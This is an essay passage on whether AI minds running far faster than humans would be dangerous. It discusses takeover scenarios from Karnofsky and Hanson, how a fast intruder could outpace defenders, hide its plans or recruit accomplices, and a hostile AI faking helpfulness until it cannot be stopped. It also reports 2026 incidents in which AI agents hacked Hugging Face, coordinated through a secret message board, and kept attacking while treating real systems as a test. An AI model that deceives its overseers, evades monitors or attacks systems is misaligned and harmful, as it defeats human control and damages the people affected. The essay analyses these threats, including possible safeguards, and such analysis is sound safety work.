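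One success in October 2026 fits either explanation. Some widely used American cryptography depends on curves generated from starting numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 but did not explain them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. An agency employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people hunted for the phrase. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for finding it.

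Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model solved the puzzle in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Valsorda reproduced the result.

Supporters of speed can point out that nothing in the answer is beyond a competent programmer. If the clock counted whole seconds, ten years would contain about 315 million possible starting values, and a home computer could try them all in minutes once somebody thought of doing so. At 1,000× speed, half an hour is about three weeks of subjective time, which is plenty for working through a long list of ordinary guesses.

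On the other reading, people had years to solve it but failed because they were searching in the wrong place. They seem to have fixated on the recollection about a joke phrase, and more time on the same search wouldn't have helped. The model did better by dropping a bad assumption. This explanation seems slightly more convincing, but a list of the model's guesses before the right one would be better evidence than the time it took.

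### Work without a proof checker

Leading models look much less impressive at everyday research. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work, which includes collecting data and writing reports about AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent.

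On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Reusing ideas worked well in mathematics, where applying a known technique to a new problem can settle a famous question. Relying on first attempts is a worse fault. A model looking for a proof can check whether an attempt failed and try again, but it has no comparable way to check whether a report has missed the main point.

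The comparison isn't perfect, because Epoch tested publicly available models, while unreleased ones produced several of the proofs. But the same model could plausibly be far better than people at one kind of work and worse at the other, as KataGo was within a single game. More speed wouldn't help much with the work it does worse. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a mind with that preference would stop improving a report long before it ran out of time.

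## Would a faster mind be dangerous?

An AI that writes mediocre reports for a research group might still be able to break into the group's computers. Whether it would do so depends on its motives as well as its abilities. Running a mind faster increases its abilities but mostly doesn't change its motives.

Motives can also change while speed and skill stay the same. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later tested non-public models with ChatGPT's ordinary settings and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

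Speed gives rare impulses more chances to occur. Christiano supposed that he might feel an urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. Most people live about 30,000 days, so such an urge would probably never come. A mind running 1,000 times faster than ours would live through a million subjective days in 2.7 calendar years, and one running a million times faster would do so in a single day.

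### What speed adds in a contest

Suppose a security team takes ten minutes to notice an intruder and block an account. An intruder running at 1,000× has a week of its own time to prepare for the block. Vinge's prisoner relied on the same advantage, which helps most when the mind knows its opponent's position, as in chess. A mind can't discover an alarm just by thinking if nobody has mentioned it. But the defenders' secrecy would have to be very good to make up for having so much less time. A firm that could work only four days a year would lose to a full-time rival even if it kept its plans perfectly secret.

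A fast mind could also look for accomplices by writing to thousands of people in turn, studying each of them first and dropping anyone who seemed doubtful. But suppose one person in a thousand would help with something plainly criminal, and one in a hundred would report the request. The mind would then be reported about ten times for every accomplice it found. It would do better to offer people ordinary jobs whose purpose they didn't know, which is slower and needs money.

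In conversation, a reply after half a second seems immediate. For a mind running at 1,000× human speed, that pause would last more than eight minutes, enough time to consider several answers and reject one that would reveal its plan. Checking a fact online would use up much of the pause, since even a tenth-of-a-second delay would last 100 subjective seconds. The mind would avoid the slips people make when rushed, but it would still make the mistakes people make even when they have plenty of time to think.

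Speed is most useful in competition. Hanson expects people to pay for faster minds when projects compete to finish first, and when each side in an important negotiation wants to out-think the other. In *Fast Em Bosses*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that one very fast manager might fill the top thousand or more management jobs in a large firm. Armed forces have similar reasons to want speed. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* quotes a military argument that autonomous systems would have an advantage over "adversaries who are limited to human planning and decision speeds".

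### What speed can't hurry

A moving body's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster would need 10,000 times the energy. To reach that speed in a hundredth of the usual time, its motors would need a million times the power. A robot arm that normally moves at two metres a second would have to reach 200, nearly the speed of an airliner. Existing machines can't do this. A mind running 100 times faster than a human's could not make a drone fly any faster than it was built to, but it would have 100 times as long to aim it.

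Hanson's solution in *The Age of Em* is a smaller body. He calculates that an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would find a body about a millimetre tall natural to control. Such a body might be good for delicate repairs, but for heavy work the mind would still depend on ordinary factories, vehicles and people, which would not speed up with it.

Distance also limits fast minds that want to work together. A signal at the speed of light takes 2/15 of a second to circle the Earth, as *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* points out. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, that is about 37 hours. Hanson estimates that even emulations running 1,000 times faster than us would have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A close-knit group of very fast minds would therefore have to live in one place, where people could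 more easily find them and cut their power.

Running a mind faster also takes a lot of power. Hanson expects the cost of extra speed to start rising more steeply at perhaps a million times human speed, but *Scales* says energy and cooling might lower the highest affordable speed. If a mind at human speed needs 10^14 operations a second, the low end of Bostrom's range, a mind at 1,000× needs about a hundred H100 chips running at their peak rate. An escaped AI could plausibly rent that many without attracting attention. A mind at 1,000,000× would need about 100,000 chips and 70 megawatts, the scale of a large data centre. These figures assume the work divides perfectly among the chips, so the real numbers would be higher.

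### Defeat by numbers

Some people think the argument about speed is unnecessary, because AIs no cleverer than people could overpower us if there were enough of them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He puts motive aside and asks whether AIs all over the world could overthrow humanity if they worked together to do it.

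He assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Developing it takes 10^30 operations, and running it takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used to develop the AI could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for one year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and soon number in the billions.

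The first figure now looks too high. According to Anthropic's chief scientist, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At that level, the same calculation gives only about 32,000 copies running for a year. But companies own far more chips than one training run needs. Ten million H100s, the number Greenblatt gave his hypothetical companies, could run about 100 million copies at Karnofsky's rate. Karnofsky's conclusion about the number of copies therefore still holds, but it depends on the total stock of chips rather than on the compute used for one training run.

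The same chips could run 100,000 minds at 1,000× instead. Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require this speed, but it would make coordination easier. Copies have to send one another messages, which a monitor might intercept, and any copy might refuse to join in. One mind at 1,000× does as much thinking as a thousand copies at normal speed, and it doesn't have to message or persuade other copies to do it.

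Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies, because they could pay, trick or threaten people into acting for them, and operate machines remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would find that alarming even if none of them could visit Earth.

People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the AIs, but he thinks they could find human allies to rent servers for them, or falsify a company's records to show useful work while they did something else. Keeping the number of AIs small might not help either. Carl Shulman describes a world with plenty of computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because one escaped AI could copy itself onto any hardware it could rent or steal.

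The best objection is that different companies and governments would have their own AIs, which could help stop an attack. Karnofsky replies that these AIs would be no use if they sided with one another against us. That is true, but he asks readers to assume that they would, so his argument shows only that a population of human-level AIs would be extremely dangerous if it united.

Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, later gave this point more weight. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from getting AIs at different companies to coordinate. He also thinks the side with 90 per cent of the resources usually wins, so responsible companies' AIs might defeat the rogue ones.

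In the same interview he suggested that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest for years while people put it in charge of more and more, and to act against them only when nobody could stop it. Speed is a handicap for this strategy because at 1,000×, a ten-year wait lasts 10,000 subjective years, and a mind that grew rigid or strange with age might not keep to the plan. It could slow itself down while it waited, but it would give up the advantage of speed during that time.

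### Many fast minds and no ruler

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an even larger population of artificial workers, but no one is conquered. Companies scan the brains of very productive people and make as many copies as there is work for. A typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed, and managers and programmers run faster. Speeds cluster at levels, each about eight times faster than the one below.

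In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks, it would grow about 170,000-fold in a year. Hanson thinks this growth comes mainly from factories that can make new workers as quickly as they make other machines, and that fast thinking adds little. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience three weeks as 57 years, so to it the economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours, which doubles in about two decades.

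No emulation rules this world, because each has rivals that are just as fast. Copies of the same person form a clan, and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages, but these clans compete through firms and cities. Ordinary humans can't earn a living by working, so they live on their investments. They get rich quickly, though their share of total wealth shrinks. Hanson compares them to today's retired people, "who we rarely kill or steal from".

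This comparison is better than it may seem, because emulations also retire after a few subjective centuries, and the cheapest way to do so is to run slowly. They would therefore have their own reasons to protect the property of slow minds. But Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two, which is one or two thousand years to a typical emulation. Humans would depend on emulations to keep enforcing their property rights for all that subjective time, and hardly any family still owns what it owned in the year 1000.

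He also concedes that strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now, partly because a leader could run faster than everyone else. Large cities might lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. So although his main scenario has no single ruler, competition wouldn't necessarily prevent one.

Bryan Caplan complains in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that Hanson's whole analysis treats emulations as just as human as we are. If Hanson were neutral about that, Caplan says, about half of the book would be about biological people. The book's limited coverage of biological people matters here because the danger in question is mostly to them, and Hanson admits that their fate is harder to predict.

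His reassurance about other kinds of AI depends on emulations arriving first. He expected the emulation economy to double many times before anyone wrote human-level AI software, and he thought a sudden takeover from one small place would then be very unlikely. That order now looks improbable, because by the end of 2026 AI models were proving famous theorems and nobody had emulated even a mouse.

### Faster than whom?

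Speed matters in a contest when a mind is faster than its opponent, or fast enough to finish before the opponent can respond. Running at 1,000× would give a mind no advantage over its colleagues in Hanson's world, where that speed is ordinary, but it would be extraordinary in ours.

In a 2024 experiment, the language model GPT-3.5 played the strategy game *StarCraft II* against the weakest of the game's built-in opponents, a program that follows fixed rules. With its usual reply time of about six seconds, GPT-3.5 won all ten games. With about 18 seconds added to each reply it won seven, with 25 it won two, and with 31 it won none. According to the experimenter, its decisions were still sensible but came too late. The result shows that an unintelligent opponent can win by being faster. It doesn't show that this would usually happen, because *StarCraft II* rewards quick reactions far more than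 most real conflicts do.

A simple model shows when a higher speed stops helping. Suppose a harmful plan takes two years of thinking and one day of unavoidable waiting, and that defenders can stop it within two days of its start. At a speed-up of *s*, the plan takes

730/*s* + 1 days.

It succeeds if *s* is more than 730. At a million-fold speed it still takes a day, so the extra speed adds almost nothing. If the waiting took three days, no speed would be enough. The plotter might also do all its thinking before it did anything suspicious. A patient person could then carry out the same plan, and speed would matter only for dealing with surprises.

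If the defenders' minds are as fast as the attacker's, most of this advantage disappears, and the result depends on numbers, skill and resources. But defenders often need permission to act, and a fast guard that must wait for a manager to approve each step is as slow as the manager. Because an intruder needs nobody's approval, defenders who want to keep up will be tempted to act without approval too.

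Fast minds competing on equal terms could also hurt slower people. On 6 May 2010, with automated traders on every side of the market, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next twenty. No automated trader was far faster than the others, but many human investors sold at absurdly low prices before they knew anything was wrong.

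### Intruders and codes in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how slowly people can respond to a real AI intruder. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by AI agents between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were doing this, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese AI model.

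OpenAI found out it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Together, the many agents averaged about one action every 25 seconds, a rate that a team of people working in shifts could have matched. The agents' persistence and numbers, and people's inattention, explain more of what happened than speed does. Two days was long enough for agents at this pace, and an intruder thinking 1,000 times faster than a person would have experienced that time as more than five years.

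The incident also bears on Karnofsky's question about coordination. Fortune describes an analysis by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research of how the agents worked together through a secret message board. But the agents all came from one company, which makes coordination much easier than it would be between rivals.

Anthropic has disclosed four intrusions by its own models, all during security tests in which a partner had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* says that in each run a single copy of Claude worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models kept to their assigned tasks and didn't hide what they did. Anthropic still considers their behaviour misaligned because they disregarded evidence that the systems were real and took reckless steps to finish the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment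 and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in a test that deliberately gave Claude internet access.

A discovery announced on 5 December is more worrying for anyone who expects defenders to keep pace. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so finding them took no factory or laboratory, but replacing the affected systems means changing software and equipment worldwide. The two companies had planned to switch their own systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A mind running at 1,000× would have more than 500 subjective years between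 the announcement and the end of that period.

We can't tell from the announcement whether the models succeeded through speed, better ideas or many attempts. But it does show that early discovery can favour defenders, since the companies told the American government first. An open letter in August made a similar argument. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's call to use "the defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that have built up for years. Defenders have this advantage only until attackers have equally good models.

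### A fast person or an unfamiliar machine

A sped-up human would at least have human motives, but so did Stalin and Mao, who caused millions of deaths with ordinary brains at ordinary speed. Societies restrain ambitious people with elections, courts and rivals, and those who escape these restraints eventually die. An emulation wouldn't have to die, and at 1,000× speed it would experience 4,000 years between elections held four years apart.

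On the other hand, people know a lot about what tempts other people. They could choose someone with a long history of decency, and they would recognise greed or resentment if it appeared. The agents at Hugging Face behaved less like human criminals. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, said the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. Several of the datasets appeared to relate to a test of AI ability. Security staff who expected an intruder to be after money would have been monitoring the wrong files.

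Hanson suggests testing emulations in simulations that they can't tell apart from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test, which he thinks would make it especially loyal. The opposite happened in some of Anthropic's incidents. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the real internet was a simulation, and continued its attack. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The model had reason to think that the test was about gaining access to the systems, whereas a person who suspects a test usually assumes that it is judging their character.

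An AI with unfamiliar motives therefore seems more dangerous than a well-chosen person of equal speed and ability. That could change after a few subjective centuries, because the person's motives might have become unfamiliar too.

### Running a mind slowly

The *StarCraft II* experimenter proposes supervising AIs that are more capable than we are by running them slowly, which would give us time to check their work and correct their aims. At a tenth of human speed, supervisors would have ten days to examine each subjective day of thought. The experimenter doesn't think slow computers would be enough on their own, because a capable mind with enough time might escape to faster ones.

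A company that slowed down its AI would fall behind a rival with a fast one, so slowing is most practical for a few dangerous tasks, or where every competitor has to follow the same rule. A less restrictive precaution is to stop a fast system when something looks wrong. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem remains unresolved, according to CyberScoop. That may be quick enough for today's agents, but a mind running at 1,000× human speed would do about three weeks of thinking in half an hour, so the pause would have to come before anyone had read the alert.
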